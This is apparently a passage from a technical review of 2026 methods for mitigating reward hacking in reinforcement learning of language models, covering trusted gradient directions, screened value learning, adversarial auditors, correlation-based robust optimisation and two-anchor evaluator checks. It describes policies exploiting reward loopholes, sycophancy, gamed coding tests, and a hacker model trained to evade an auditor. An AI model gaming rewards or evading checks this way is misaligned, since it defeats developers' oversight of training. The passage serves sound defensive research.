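This measure of drift contains no evidence about true quality. A reward that gave every answer the same score would cause no drift, so the rule would choose it. The rule could also favour a reward model that shares the policy's existing biases, because optimising for that model would change the policy very little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. The independent evidence in their experiments comes from the answer checks and unit tests, and a wrong answer that passes them would still earn credit for the other rewards.

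### Starting from clean data

Where no program can check every answer, developers may still have some examples they trust. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use such examples to restrict how training can change a model. They first train it briefly on clean data and record how each weight matrix changes. A standard decomposition splits each change into directions, ordered by size. Reinforcement learning then replaces each gradient $G$ with its component along the top $K$ directions:

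$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger ones. Like the token-support measure of Dai, Chen and colleagues, this reading reflects familiarity with the data, but it applies to weight updates instead of responses.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. In ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it didn't reach that level in 400 steps, and with five or ten, it stayed below that level for about 200 steps. The next table shows true reward, measured with the loophole removed. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation are two existing methods for making training smoother.

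| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The advantage after two passes is large, but the table may end just before hacking begins in the runs with five and ten directions. Two passes take about 190 steps if the batch size that Deng and colleagues report counts individual responses. Slower learning could also explain some of the delay, since the projection discards part of every gradient, and a comparison with a lower learning rate would test this. But slower learning can't explain all of it, because all three versions reached a higher peak than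 ordinary training.

The trusted directions don't depend on the reward, but someone has to know which data are clean. The method also restricts only how a weight matrix's outputs change, not which inputs trigger the change. It wouldn't block a hack that used the same directions as legitimate learning.

Clean data can also train a model that screens new experience. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, test this in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile pays +5 each time, and the most profitable way to keep using it pushes the box down. When the agent has a new experience, the method works as follows:

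1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, but only one learns from the new experience.
2. It scores each copy's behaviour with a frozen estimator, which adds a reward model's predictions over the next few steps to a prediction of the value of everything after them.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

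The estimator starts with data from a version of the world without the faulty tile, so it gives a low score to a policy that pushes the box down. Across four grid worlds and three robot tasks, the screened agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the faults. Screening gave no benefit in the box world without the clean starting data, but it worked in every run with 300 steps of pretraining. This suggests that the protection comes from the data and not simply from having a second model.

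If the estimator's estimate of the true return is within $\epsilon$ for both copies, the method provably never accepts an experience that lowers the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. For example, if the estimates can be off by up to 3, the method could still accept an experience that lowers the true return by 6. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could accumulate. The estimator must also be accurate for the copy that has learned to hack, whose behaviour may be unlike anything in the clean data.

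The estimator is frozen only while it compares the two copies. Between comparisons, it learns from the experiences it has accepted, so accepting one hack can lead it to rate later hacks more highly. Opryshko and colleagues saw a related problem in a version that compared the agent before and after a single update. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model and the value estimate already favoured the new behaviour, so this version didn't reliably prevent hacking.

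To save computing time, the method skips the check when the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction. If the reward model already overvalues something, the check may never run. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles endlessly to collect bonuses. A reward model that had learned to value the bonuses would not reject this behaviour.

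In one of the grid worlds, the agent's job was to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket made every tomato look watered. Screening worked there only when the comparison used a further source of outside evidence, a model of the world that tracked the tomatoes' actual state. In another test, the researchers removed the screening and trained agents on a reward model fitted only to the clean data. These agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so a clean reward model may often provide most of the benefit.

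### An auditor that reads the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a separate classifier to recognise exploits. One language model, the hacker, learns to write responses that earn high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network, the auditor, learns to tell them from genuine responses, while the hacker also learns to evade it. Once this contest is over, the frozen auditor's estimate $A$ that a response is genuine determines how much reward the response keeps during ordinary training:

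$$r_{\text{gated}} = r\,A^{\gamma}$$

On a test set of high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine responses an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The auditor gave genuine responses an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a genuine response with the auditor's average estimate would keep 79% of its reward, and an exploit would keep 4%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

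| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | Audited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gamed coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The audited model was also about as helpful as the model from ordinary training and solved slightly more coding problems. Retraining the reward model on the same responses helped less, so the improvement can't have come entirely from the hacker's examples.

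The auditor is less independent than its separate training suggests, because its only input is the reward model's internal features. If the reward model represents a good response and an exploit in the same way, the auditor can't tell them apart. Its training labels also depend on the original preference data. The genuine examples are responses that people preferred, and Beigi and colleagues checked them against task-specific measures of quality to reduce circularity. A hacker's response counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred response but shifts the features in a different direction than people's preferences do. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss errors that come from the preference data.

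The auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and on whether the responses were genuine. An error rate measured on a fixed test set can greatly understate the problem after training, because training could make the missed exploits much more common. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a policy's initial responses are exploits that score 2, genuine responses score 1, and the auditor misses 8.6% of exploits and removes all the reward from the rest. At $\beta = 0.2$, exploits make up 94% of the best policy's responses without the auditor and 59% with it.

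An auditor also needs training examples of the kind of hacking it will have to detect. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or response length detected the other fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. When gaming coding tests was either the training task or the test task, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance.

### Relying on an assumed correlation

Developers can also do without a separate check if they know how closely the proxy follows true quality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $\rho$ under the starting policy, then train against the worst-case true reward consistent with that correlation.

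To see how this works, scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the starting policy. The true reward is then $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let $m$ be the new policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ the starting policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$, which measures how far the new policy has moved. The average remainder can't be lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$, so the true reward is at least

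$$\rho\,m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

With $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the guaranteed change in true reward is +0.46 if the correlation is 0.9, but −0.37 if it is 0.5. The same policy is therefore certain to improve true reward in the first case but could reduce it in the second, and the proxy alone can't show which correlation is right. Liu and colleagues leave the value for the developer to choose. In their experiments, their approach gave better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalises distance from the starting policy. The assumed correlation offers no protection on responses that the starting policy never produces, because it places no limit on their true reward.

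### Two anchors and a certificate

A developer could estimate this correlation, or the error that a panel of judges shares, by comparing the scores with an outside measure of quality, called an anchor. The judges' scores alone can't reveal their shared error, as an earlier section explained. But the anchor has errors of its own, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows how they distort the comparison.

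If the panel's average score has error $e$ and the anchor has an unrelated error $\eta_1$, subtracting the anchor from the panel's score gives $e - \eta_1$, which has variance $\mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_1)$. The same $\eta_1$ enters every judge's measured error, so disagreement between judges doesn't change. A poor anchor therefore makes a good panel appear to have a large common bias.

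A second anchor with error $\eta_2$ can remove this effect. Instead of the variance of one set of measured errors, the correction uses the covariance between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\,e-\eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(e) - \mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

If all three errors are independent, only $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ remains. In simulations with a true variance of 0.625, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as the anchor's noise increased, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at about 0.62.

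The other terms show what happens when the errors aren't independent. An error shared by the two anchors makes the panel look worse than it is. An error the anchors share with the judges is more dangerous, because it makes the panel look better than it is. If both anchors contain the judges' entire shared error, that error cancels from both differences, and the correction misses it, however large it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

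Researchers compared two held-out reward models from different families, using each as an anchor. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each anchor's score were true quality plus its own unrelated noise, the covariance between the scores would equal the variance of true quality, which can't be negative. The negative correlation on open-ended prompts is therefore strong evidence against this assumption. On those prompts, the estimated loss of quality from the panel's choices was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. So far, the correction has worked only in simulations where the researchers made the errors independent.

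Afrin and Shihab also use two anchors to derive a certificate, an upper limit on the variance of the panel's error. For each of $m$ prompts, they take a pair of responses and calculate the difference between their measured errors, once with each anchor. Half the average product of the two differences is the estimated variance, $\hat v$. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the true variance is at most

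$$\hat v + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. On mathematics problems, the median estimate was only 0.017, but with 80 pairs the added term was about 0.61. The resulting limits on score inflation were uninformative in all 855 cases, because each was as large as the score range allowed. Reducing the added term to 0.017 means making it 36 times smaller, which takes about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000.

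One of the anchors in this test was an exact answer check, so a lack of data alone was enough to make the certificate uninformative. This is partly because the formula allows for the widest spread of errors the score range permits. A formula based on the observed spread might need far fewer pairs.

### When the check becomes a target

The main objection to outside checks is that they stop being independent once training uses them. If a check affects the reward, training favours responses that the check wrongly accepts. The verifier, the auditor and even human approval can then become part of the proxy that training optimises.

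The check can still be useful, because a bad response now has to get past both the original reward and the check, which may be much harder. But training will push the policy toward errors that the two share, so the independence measured before training may not last.

A check stays more independent if the developer uses it to measure the results of training rather than to guide training. Suppose a developer uses 400 labelled questions to choose among 20 versions of a model, all about 70% accurate. With the standard error of 2.3 percentage points from the earlier example, the bound for the best of $n$ candidates implies that, on average, the winner's measured accuracy should exceed its true accuracy by at most about 5.6 points. Retesting the winner on fresh questions would remove this inflation from the final estimate. Training on the 400 questions gives the model many more opportunities to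 fit their peculiarities than choosing among 20 versions does.

Even a test that never affects the reward can gradually lose its value. If developers change the training method whenever the test result is disappointing, they are also searching for methods that do well on that test. They therefore need to replace the test from time to time, or keep a second test only for final decisions.

### What independence costs

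| Evidence | Main cost | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | People's time for every response | Biases shared with earlier labellers; work too difficult to judge |
| Verifier | Writing the program and obtaining correct answers | Wrong answers that pass; anything outside the task it covers |
| Held-out judge | Running another model | Errors shared with the reward model |
| Frozen model | Clean training data and extra computation | Errors already in the model; unfamiliar behaviour |

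Verifiers are usually the best choice where they exist, because each additional check uses few resources. But they can be uninformative if a task is too hard. When Afrin and Shihab tried to use programming tests as an anchor, none of the model's programs passed, so the tests couldn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

Frozen models need no new labels during training, but using them can add substantial computation. Training on robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the screening method of Opryshko and colleagues. Trust-Anchored Gating needs a short training run for each reward, and adversarial auditing needs a second language model and access to the reward model's internal features.

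It is practical to score every response with a held-out judge, but checking the judge's independence requires true labels, and a few labels can't make up for a weak judge. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2025 result by Dorner and colleagues on methods that use a small set of true labels to correct a judge's scores. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, these methods can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most about half.

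Human labels are slow to collect, but a useful measurement may not need many. At two minutes per judgement, 400 labels take about 13 hours, while the 100,000 pairs for the certificate would take more than 3,000 hours. The labels are most informative when they cover responses that the current policy produces and the automatic checks accept. If people examine 300 randomly chosen responses of this kind and find no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1%, the rate of the shared failure in the opening example, would take about 3,000 responses with no errors.
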